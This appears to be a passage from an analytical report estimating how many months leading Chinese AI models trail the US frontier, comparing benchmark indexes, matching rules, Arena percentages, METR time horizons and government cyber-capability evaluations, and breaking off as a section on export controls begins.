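*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability a model needs to score 50%. The extra number, α, is a slope for each benchmark. If a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, a small increase in capability takes models from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them, so the slope is steep. A benchmark that mixes easy tasks with very hard ones has a gentle slope. CAISI's formula can describe that mixture without α because it gives each task its own difficulty.

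Epoch AI uses overall benchmark scores, so it can include results published by others without knowing which individual tasks a model solved. Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after dropping models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Some of the variation in scores, however, comes from outside testers running models in different ways and with different software around them.

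The numbering is also arbitrary. The paper set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reading. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes every other score. On this scale, the highest score among available models has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

Both methods treat a model's ability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge cannot be strictly true. Claude models did better than their formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. A lag in months is therefore an average over many skills. A developer that is eight months behind overall may be level with the leader in mathematics and well over a year behind in another skill.

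### From points to months

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two kinds of gap. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the capability that the leader has now. News reports nearly always give the backward-looking gap, which depends only on models that already exist. The forward-looking gap is a forecast.

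The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are equal only if both sides improve at the same pace. Suppose a follower is 10.5 ECI points behind. If the leader gains 14 points a year, the backward-looking gap is 10.5 ÷ 14 years, or nine months. If the follower gains only 10.5 points a year (an invented figure), it needs a year to reach the leader's present level, and that year is the forward-looking gap. In July 2026 scaling01 put the Chinese gap at about five months looking backward and, from trend lines, eleven months looking forward. The forward-looking gap is the relevant one for anyone considering a pause by the leaders, because it is how long the pause could last before a follower caught up. It is also harder to estimate, since a pause might change the follower's pace.

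Even the backward-looking gap needs a matching rule, because the follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. Matching the follower to the leader's next model above that score understates the gap, because the follower has not quite reached that model, while matching it to the next model below overstates the gap. A third method fits a smooth line through the scores of the leader's successive best models and finds when the line passed the follower's score. scaling01 prefers fitted lines, which average out chance variation in release dates, but notes that they depend on the assumed shape of the line and can hide a sudden change of pace.

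Epoch AI uses a different rule. It looks for the last day on which the best American model was no better than the Chinese one, counting two models as equal if they are within one point of each other. The table applies all four rules to V4 Pro, which has 149.24 points in Epoch AI's September data.

| Rule | American reference point | Date | Lag of V4 Pro at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next leading model below | o3-pro, 147.51 points | 10 June 2025 | 10.4 months |
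| Fitted trend | Line reaches 149.26 points | 17 July 2025 | 9.2 months |
| Next leading model above | GPT-5, 150.00 points | 7 August 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Last day level, within one point | Day GPT-5 Pro came out with 150.29 points | 7 October 2025 | 6.5 months |

The same score on the same index gives a lag of six and a half to ten and a half months, depending on the rule used. Epoch AI's rule gives the shortest lag because the American lead barely moved between August and October 2025, and the rule counts from the end of that flat stretch. The rule can also be sensitive to small differences in score. GPT-5 Pro scored 1.05 points above V4 Pro. If the gap had been 0.06 points smaller, the rule would have treated the two models as equal, and the lag would have dropped to about five months.

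The score itself is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for V4 Pro is 147.5 to 151.2 points, which at 14 points a year is roughly a month and a half either way. A lag given to the nearest month, without stating the rule used to calculate it, is more precise than the method allows. Comparisons over time are more reliable, provided that the rule and the tests stay the same.

All these rules use release dates, so they measure the distance to the public frontier only.

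### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. It ran the model on rented chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and tested it and the American models on the same nine benchmarks in five domains. The table also includes GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that is a useful comparison.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
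|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 32% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 41% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 87% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 46% | No result | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 90% | 100% |
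| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 92% | 99% |
| All five | Fitted score in points | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 1,260 ± 28 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 difficult security puzzles, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's result from a sample of them. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a working command-line program in a different programming language.

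V4 Pro is 460 points below GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day earlier. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a given task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, which means GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. GPT-5.5 would solve a harder task, one that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, about 61% of the time, and it would solve an easier task, one that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, about 99% of the time.

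GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on one mathematics contest, so its score there sets no upper limit on its odds of success. On the other benchmarks in the table, the difference in odds is far less than fourteenfold. Even on the security puzzles, where the scores are 71% and 32%, the odds differ only about fivefold. The model of the test-taker predicts this, because a benchmark contains many tasks that both AI models nearly always solve and many that neither does, which makes the difference over the whole benchmark smaller than the difference on the tasks in between.

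To convert points to months, CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5, an American model of similar ability that was about eight months old. It also fitted trend lines to the best American and Chinese models over time, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and these were also roughly eight months apart. If GPT-5 had about 800 points, the American frontier rose some 54 points a month between August 2025 and April 2026. At that rate, the 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's score equals only about two weeks, so sampling error can't explain a disagreement of several months about this model.

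### Why DeepSeek found a smaller gap

DeepSeek estimated that V4 Pro trailed the leading models by three to six months. The benchmark results in its technical report suggest a smaller gap. CAISI interpreted them as showing that V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

CAISI rated DeepSeek's V4 Pro lower than DeepSeek did mainly because it used different benchmarks. On the six benchmarks where V4 Pro does well, it is zero to seven percentage points behind GPT-5.5. It is 33 to 39 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which DeepSeek's report featured. Differences in how the tests were run explain less of the disagreement. When CAISI repeated DeepSeek's test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reproduced the published score. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified do tend to be lower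 than other testers', probably because of the instructions, software and computing budget it gives the models.

CAISI weights each domain equally, and each benchmark equally within its domain. Among the nine tests here, the security puzzles and ARC-AGI-2 get 20% each, since each is the only test in its domain, and PortBench gets 10%. The three tests with large gaps therefore make up half the total weight. The three mathematics contests together get 20%, although every model in the table scored at least 90% on all of them, so they can hardly distinguish between strong models.

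V4 Pro almost keeps up with GPT-5.5 on the public software test but falls far behind on PortBench, which no developer has seen. This is only weak evidence that DeepSeek trained its model towards the well-known public tests, because GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, has nearly the same profile. Its results are within three points of V4 Pro's on both software tests and identical on the security puzzles. This suggests that the public tests have become too easy to show the difference between a good model and the best one. It is still a problem that developers choose which results to publish, whatever their motive. scaling01 points out that Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3 in July, none of which covered cybersecurity.

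CAISI's side is open to a fair objection too. Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, and the tests on which V4 Pro does worst include some that a US government body built for itself. Readers must therefore take a good deal on trust when an American agency reports a long Chinese lag on secret tests. CAISI replies that it fixed its overall set of benchmarks in advance and did not pick them according to the results. Keeping a test private also prevents developers from training models on its questions.

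Choosing the tests beforehand prevents a tester from dropping benchmarks on which the Chinese model did well, but it does not show that the five domains were the right ones or that each deserves a fifth of the weight. V4 Pro would look much closer to the frontier if science and mathematics made up most of the score. For assessing catastrophic risk, hacking and long software tasks probably deserve at least the weight CAISI gave them.

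Two facts make CAISI's result more believable despite its secrecy. V4 Pro also trails on ARC-AGI-2, by 33 points, and a non-government group, the ARC Prize Foundation, controls that test's questions. Epoch AI, using its own collection of benchmarks and a different formula, also places V4 Pro just below GPT-5. Eight months is a better estimate for this model than two, and DeepSeek's upper figure of six is close to what Epoch AI's matching rule would give.

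### Why a gap of 2.7% says little

Some widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the performance gap between the United States and China had effectively closed, and reported that the top American model led by 2.7% in March 2026. That figure is based on scores from Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of 1,464.

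Arena's points are also Elo-like, so the 39-point gap puts the odds that a voter prefers the American model at 10^(39/400), or about 1.25 to 1. That means the American model wins about 56% of the comparisons in which voters choose a side.

The percentage has no such meaning, because the zero of an Elo scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's score, the scores would be 503 and 464 and the gap would be 8.4%, though voters would behave as before. If it added 1,000, the gap would be 1.6%. Saying that one model is 2.7% better is like saying that a day at 20°C is twice as warm as a day at 10°C, when the ratio would be different in Fahrenheit.

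A win rate of 56% shows that ordinary users would often not notice which model they had, but not that the models are nearly equal on hard problems, since both may do well on everyday requests such as a recipe or a polite email. Arena's 39 points also can't be compared with CAISI's 460. Both scales use 400 points for a tenfold change in odds, but Arena's are the odds of winning a vote and CAISI's are the odds of solving a task.

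Stanford HAI itself warns that a model's Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to Arena. It cites research showing that training on more Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from the site, and that developers who can privately test different versions of a model have an advantage. A developer could therefore close a gap on Arena that remains on other tests.

### What a month is worth

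How much more the leader's model can do depends on both the lag in months and the speed of progress. The most widely used measure of that speed comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

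To find it, METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do the tasks and records how long they take. It runs each AI model several times on every task, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are therefore the time a person would need, and the model usually finishes several times faster. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

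*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a lag of *L* months corresponds to a factor of 2^(*L*/3.6) in task length, which is about 2.6 for five months and 4.7 for eight. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, so a developer five months behind would be at about ten hours, and one eight months behind at a little under six.

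The factor depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's original data showed a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while its revised tasks showed one about every 4.3 months since 2023 (METR, 2026).

| Doubling time | Factor for a five-month lag | Factor for an eight-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to 2025) | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 4.3 months (since 2023, as estimated in January 2026) | 2.2 | 3.6 |
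| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 2.6 | 4.7 |

As progress speeds up, a follower that stays eight months behind falls further behind in ability. Faster progress can also shrink a follower's lag in months while the gap in ability stays the same. Reports that China has "closed the gap" because its lag in months has fallen may therefore reflect only faster progress by everyone.

ECI gives a rough check on the factor. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts its time horizon fairly well, and their formula implies that horizons grew about 7.6-fold a year in 2025. That is a factor of 3.9 over eight months, which falls between the last two rows of the table. The check is not independent, because they fitted the formula to METR's data.

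The conversion is least reliable for the most capable models. Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and in January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Its tasks are also tidier than most real work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal that a program can check, and none depends on knowing a company's history or customers.

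*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that the task lengths forecasters derive from ECI scores and METR's results are far longer than those seen in real work. At an 80% success rate, the derived lengths were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If they were too long by the same factor for every model, the ratio between a leader and a follower would still be correct, because the factor would cancel out. But Naam also finds that the task lengths OpenAI observed grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the charts predict. If that is right, eight months of progress multiplies task length by less than 4.7 in everyday research. The 4.7 figure would still apply to well-defined tasks that a program can check, and breaking into a computer system is often one of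 them.

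## What the measurements found

Estimates from the year to December 2026 put the Chinese lag at between a couple of weeks and about eight months. The testers' choices of benchmarks and matching rules explain much of that spread. The lag also changes over time, shrinking when a Chinese developer releases a strong model and growing again as the leading American developers improve theirs.

### From GPT-4 to GLM-5.2

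Epoch AI has the longest series of measurements. Every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

The lag has varied widely around the average. In July 2025 the best Chinese model on the index, one of Alibaba's Qwen3 family, scored about 145 points, and the best American model, Grok 4, scored 147. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's V3.2 came out in November and December and also scored about 145, but by then Google's Gemini 3 Pro had raised the American record to 154. The Chinese lag had grown by a month every month since July because the best Chinese score had stayed at about 145.

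The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, used other groups' data to compare open-weight models with closed ones. It put the gap at four to eight months, narrower than it had been two years earlier. This is close to a comparison of China with the United States, because most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese and the leading closed ones American.

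Epoch AI made the same comparison for 2026, with models up to May. Since January, open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. These two averages at first seem inconsistent, because American developers took eight and a half months to gain about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A developer can be only a few months behind the leader and still have a much less capable model if the leader has just sped up. The American record stayed near 150 points from August 2025 until 18 November, when Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5, and by March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro had 157.7. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which came out on 7 April 2026, scored 149.9. That was less than five months after the American record was last near 150, but nearly 8 points below the leader.

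Two governments tested GLM-5.2 soon after its release on 16 June 2026. CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Its hacking capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

The British test covered only hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks, the easiest suited to a technically minded beginner and the hardest to a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

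AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, where an attack takes many steps in a fixed order. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag combines the results from the short tasks and the networks. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

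AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it comes from only a few networks. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from either test. The four-to-seven-month figure measures the lag in hacking, though news reports often give it as the Chinese lag in general.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

According to Axios, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that Chinese developers were six to twelve months behind, until Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, then published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, which describes that report, puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

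scaling01 examined the claim with two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, K3 fell between Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days older, and Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days older. That makes a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, with a central estimate of about 1.5. Even the index on which K3 did best puts it more than five weeks behind.

The lag was about three times as long on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI had not yet scored K3, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from benchmark results that Epoch AI and Moonshot had published. That score was between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Fitted trend lines gave a lag of 2.9 months on the first index and 6.1 months on the ECI.

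The two indexes give different results because their contents differ. K3 is best at agent tasks (multi-step jobs that a model carries out with software tools) and short programming problems, which made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time. scaling01 regards that index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a better measure of general ability. That seems right, but the ECI result is imprecise. The 90% range for K3's score, 153.9 to 158.2 points, runs from roughly the level of GPT-5.2 Pro to that of GPT-5.5, so the lag could be anywhere from about three to seven months.

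Two writers who follow new models closely also doubted that K3 had caught up. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and thought it did better on benchmarks than in practical use. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, noticed some brittleness and suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 towards popular benchmarks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but K3's weaker results on tests that Moonshot did not publish also suggest such tuning.

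### Has the gap grown since July?

The headline figures kept falling into the autumn. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the news company, measures the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that this gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. China Daily reports that it fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. These percentages can't be converted into months, but they suggest that the gap on those tests was narrowing.

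Other claims gave the gap in months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate of four months from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that before DeepSeek's breakthrough the gap was two to three years, and that it had since narrowed to two or three months. The figure of two to three years is hard to accept, since the longest gap Epoch AI found is fourteen months.

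On 27 October Artificial Analysis published version 5 of its index, which used different tests, and the same models looked much further apart. Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying users on 23 October, before the change. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) recorded its score that day as 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all had 53.

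| Model | Older version, 23 October 2026 | Version 5, 27 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 |

The distance between Moonshot and the leader went from 3 points to 12 without any change in either model. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 moved even more. It scored 60 on an earlier version of the test in August, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*, and 32 on version 5. These jumps came from changes in the tests, so they can't show that the gap grew.

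The change since then does reflect the models. By early December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 18 points on version 5, so the gap to the leader had grown by half in about six weeks.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the newest estimate of the lag in time, uses a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which was designed to compare models from different years. It measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score and the day the developer published the open model's weights. The lag was 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 days for K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November.

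By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It had 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September, and Fable 5.2 now led with 368. Measured in months, the lag was about the same as when Moonshot released K3's weights in July. It had shrunk when K3.1 Pro came out, then grown by a day each day. The gap in points had grown since October because Anthropic had released a much stronger model and Moonshot had not.

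A lag of 93 days is probably near the middle of the range Moonshot covers between releases. K3.1 Pro came out 99 days after K3, and if its successor takes as long, it will arrive at the end of January 2027. By then K3.1 Pro would be five months behind on this index. Plans that depend on the lag should use its range over a whole cycle, because it is always lowest on release day.

Some observers expect the lag to grow over the longer term. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that it could reach nine months as the United States tightened chip controls and acted against distillation. The December scores are too early to confirm this forecast about the effect of new restrictions.

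| Date of estimate | Source | Models compared | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best US models | ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| December 2025 | AISI | Open-weight and closed models | Other groups' data | 4 to 8 months |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | ECI | 4 months on average |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 | Five domains | About 8 months |
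| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | Four domains | 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older Claude and GPT models | Hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 with GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
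| July 2026 | thezvi | Kimi K3 and the closed frontier | Judgement | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| October 2026 | Zhang, in China Daily | Chinese and US models | Judgement | 2 to 3 months |
| 4 November 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1 | Progress Index | 2.1 months |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1 | Progress Index | 3.1 months |

### How long Moonshot took to reach Fable 5

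Raschka's figures also allow a rough check on forecasts of the forward-looking gap. In July scaling01 extended the trend lines to estimate when Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model that spring, which had an estimated ECI score of 161. Moonshot's trend line reached that score on 23 December 2026, about eight and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Z.ai's reached it at the end of the year.

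Z.ai's chief executive was about as optimistic in June, telling Elon Musk that a GLM model would reach the Mythos class before the first quarter of 2027, according to *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Moonshot may have been faster than either forecast. Fable 5.1 was the first publicly available closed model to reach K3.1 Pro's 337 points on the Progress Index, so Fable 5 must have scored less. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and K3.1 Pro passed it four and a half months later. K3.1 Pro appeared six and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which has almost the same ECI score as Fable 5 (161 against 160).

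This suggests that a Chinese developer can match a leading American model on ordinary coding and office tasks in less than half a year. If the American leaders had stopped at Fable 5, they would have lost their lead on those tasks by the end of October. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because scaling01 made it for the ECI, on which Kimi K3 looked weaker.

### How the gap varies by skill

Chinese models do best at web design and everyday programming. Udinmwen reported that GLM-5.2 ranked first for web pages, ahead of Fable 5, on Design Arena, a site that compares models' design skills. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's test of front-end coding, which produces the parts of a website that users see. scaling01 found that K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. That skill matters more than web design for catching up, because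 it makes a developer's own experiments faster and cheaper.

Programming results become mixed on harder or private tests. K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which models work by typing commands to a computer. FrontierCode 2.0, a private test, measures whether models can make changes to real software that its maintainers would accept. The best open-weight model on that test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 18 percentage points below Opus 5.5.

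| Skill | Test | Chinese model | Strongest US result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at a computer's command line | Terminal-Bench 4.0, October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% | Below 67% |
| School-level contest mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025, July | GLM-5.2, 99% | GPT-5.5, 100% |
| Code that maintainers would accept | FrontierCode 2.0, October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28% | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
| Research-level physics | CritPt v2, hard questions, October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 45% | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
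| Scientific research tasks | Terminal-Bench-Science, October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 34% | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
| Expert knowledge and reasoning | HLE-Diamond, October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 37% | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | PortBench, July | GLM-5.2, 42% | Claude Mythos Preview, 80% |

The contrast is clearest in mathematics. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of the best American score on all three school-level contests. On FrontierMath's much harder problems, Kimi K3, a later and stronger model, still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, so the lag in advanced mathematics is at least seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 33-point shortfall on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles showed a similar gap in abstract reasoning.

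The hardest tests exaggerate the difference a little. To make the CritPt set, Artificial Analysis removed 30 of 70 physics questions because seven frontier models had solved them in every attempt. Removing questions that strong models find easy spreads their scores further apart. But the gaps on the research tasks and the expert questions are just as large. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, acknowledged the weakness too, telling China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools.

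The most detailed evidence is on hacking, because two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes an exercise in which a model tries to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the testers estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

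| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws, out of 41, with which the model took full control | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier, but far behind the leaders. It completed one attack, and UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulation was easier than a real network because nobody was defending it and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

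Rapid American progress explains why the gap in hacking is large even though AISI found a short lag in the same field. GLM-5.2 matched American models from February, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. The lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's level and leaves out how much the leader has gained since. AISI says its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

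In CAISI's July tests, Kimi K3 scored 32% at turning flaws into attacks. GPT-5.5 had scored 41% and Mythos Preview 57% on the same test, so K3 had not reached the frontier's April level and was more than three months behind on that skill. The two rounds of testing are not exactly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the first and 24% in the second, but a difference of a few points would not change the conclusion.

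### Models the public has not seen

All these lags run between release dates, but a developer has a model before it releases it. If American leaders typically use a new model in-house for *x* months before release, and Chinese developers for *y* months, then

real gap = public gap + *x* − *y*

The public gap understates the real one only if the Americans wait longer. Knowing that they wait is not enough.

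Claude Mythos Preview gives one value for *x*. Anthropic's employees could use it from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April, six weeks later. scaling01 cautions that the February version may not have been the same as the one announced. Anthropic released Fable 5, a flagship model of about the same ability, on 9 June. The public frontier was therefore up to three and a half months behind what Anthropic had in-house.

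Leaving out Mythos Preview makes the leader look weaker at a given date, but it hardly changes a lag measured back to the first stronger model. On the ECI, K3 was just below GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out on 5 March. Counting Mythos Preview from 24 February as the first stronger model would lengthen K3's lag by nine days. Assuming that OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 Pro for some weeks before releasing it would lengthen the lag more.

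In CAISI's tests, the size of the gap depended heavily on which American model GLM-5.2 was compared with. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 and 38 behind Mythos Preview. On the test of turning flaws into attacks, the gaps were 17 and 36 points. A comparison with only Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship from May, would therefore have shown about half the gap to Mythos Preview. Comparing Chinese models with those from all the American developers reduces this error, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview on PortBench.

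American developers may also be waiting longer to release finished models. scaling01 argued in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models because the law on releasing systems with dangerous hacking or weapons-related abilities was unclear. On this view, K3 looked close only because Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 were finished but unreleased. Fable 5.1 came out nearly seven weeks after K3, which fits the argument but doesn't prove that Anthropic had finished it by July.

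There is less evidence about *y*, the delay in China. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, and K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after announcing it. Z.ai also offered GLM-5.3 as a closed model in August before publishing the weights. Customers were already using these models before the weights were published, so we can infer little from these delays about how long the developers had the models before offering them to customers.

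Chinese developers compete for customers and investors, which gives them a strong reason to release quickly, and they may spend less time on checks. scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing by American developers could add about another month to the real gap. But a Chinese company short of chips might be unable to serve a finished model to millions of people, which could lengthen the delay between finishing the model and releasing it.

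Chinese developers can also release a model while holding back one of its abilities. Moonshot AI measured how well K3.1 Pro could write working attacks on software, and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights. Outside tests of the public version's hacking ability, which outsiders most want to know about, therefore understate what Moonshot knows how to build.

On balance, *x* is probably larger than *y* by about one to three months. This correction is much less certain than the public gap itself, because the upper end comes from a single American model and the estimate for the Chinese side is based mostly on incentives.

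### Why the estimates disagree, and the range they support

The estimates differ most because of the choice of tests. Depending on the tests, Kimi K3 was a month and a half or about five months behind, and K3.1 Pro was 3 or 12 points behind. Lags are short on public tests of common tasks and longer on new, difficult or private ones. Artificial Analysis says that 60% of version 5 relies on questions or answers that developers can't see, which is a good reason to give its wider gap more weight.

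Scores also depend on test conditions. Most developers let users choose how much computing a model spends on an answer, and Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5.5 at 35 on its lowest setting and 58 on its highest. That 23-point difference is almost twice the 12-point gap between Opus 5.5 and K3.1 Pro, so a tester who runs one model at its highest setting and the other at a lower one could make the gap disappear or double. The instructions given to a model have a smaller effect. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5 to 10% lower.

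People also use different release dates to calculate the lag. Raschka uses the date the weights were published, which is the right date for determining when anyone could run the model. If we instead use 23 October, when customers could first use K3.1 Pro, its lag at release falls from 64 days to 52.

The evidence suggests that in early December 2026 the best Chinese model was three to six months behind the public frontier in general ability. The three-month figure is Raschka's, and the six-month figure allows for the ECI, which put Kimi K3's lag one and a half to two and a half months longer than the Progress Index did. The gap is probably longer when unreleased models are included, perhaps four to nine months.

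This range covers only Moonshot, and Z.ai and DeepSeek are further behind. The range is wider for particular skills, from no lag in web design to at least seven months in advanced mathematics.

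## Computing power under US export controls

In early December 2026 the best Chinese model was three to six months behind the public frontier, even though Chinese developers have far less computing power than their American competitors. The United States has restricted China's supply of advanced chips since October 2022 and tightened the restrictions again in November 2026. A rough formula for converting a shortage of computing power into months of lag gives a longer lag than testers have measured, so something besides chips must be helping the Chinese developers.

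### Why fewer chips mean later models

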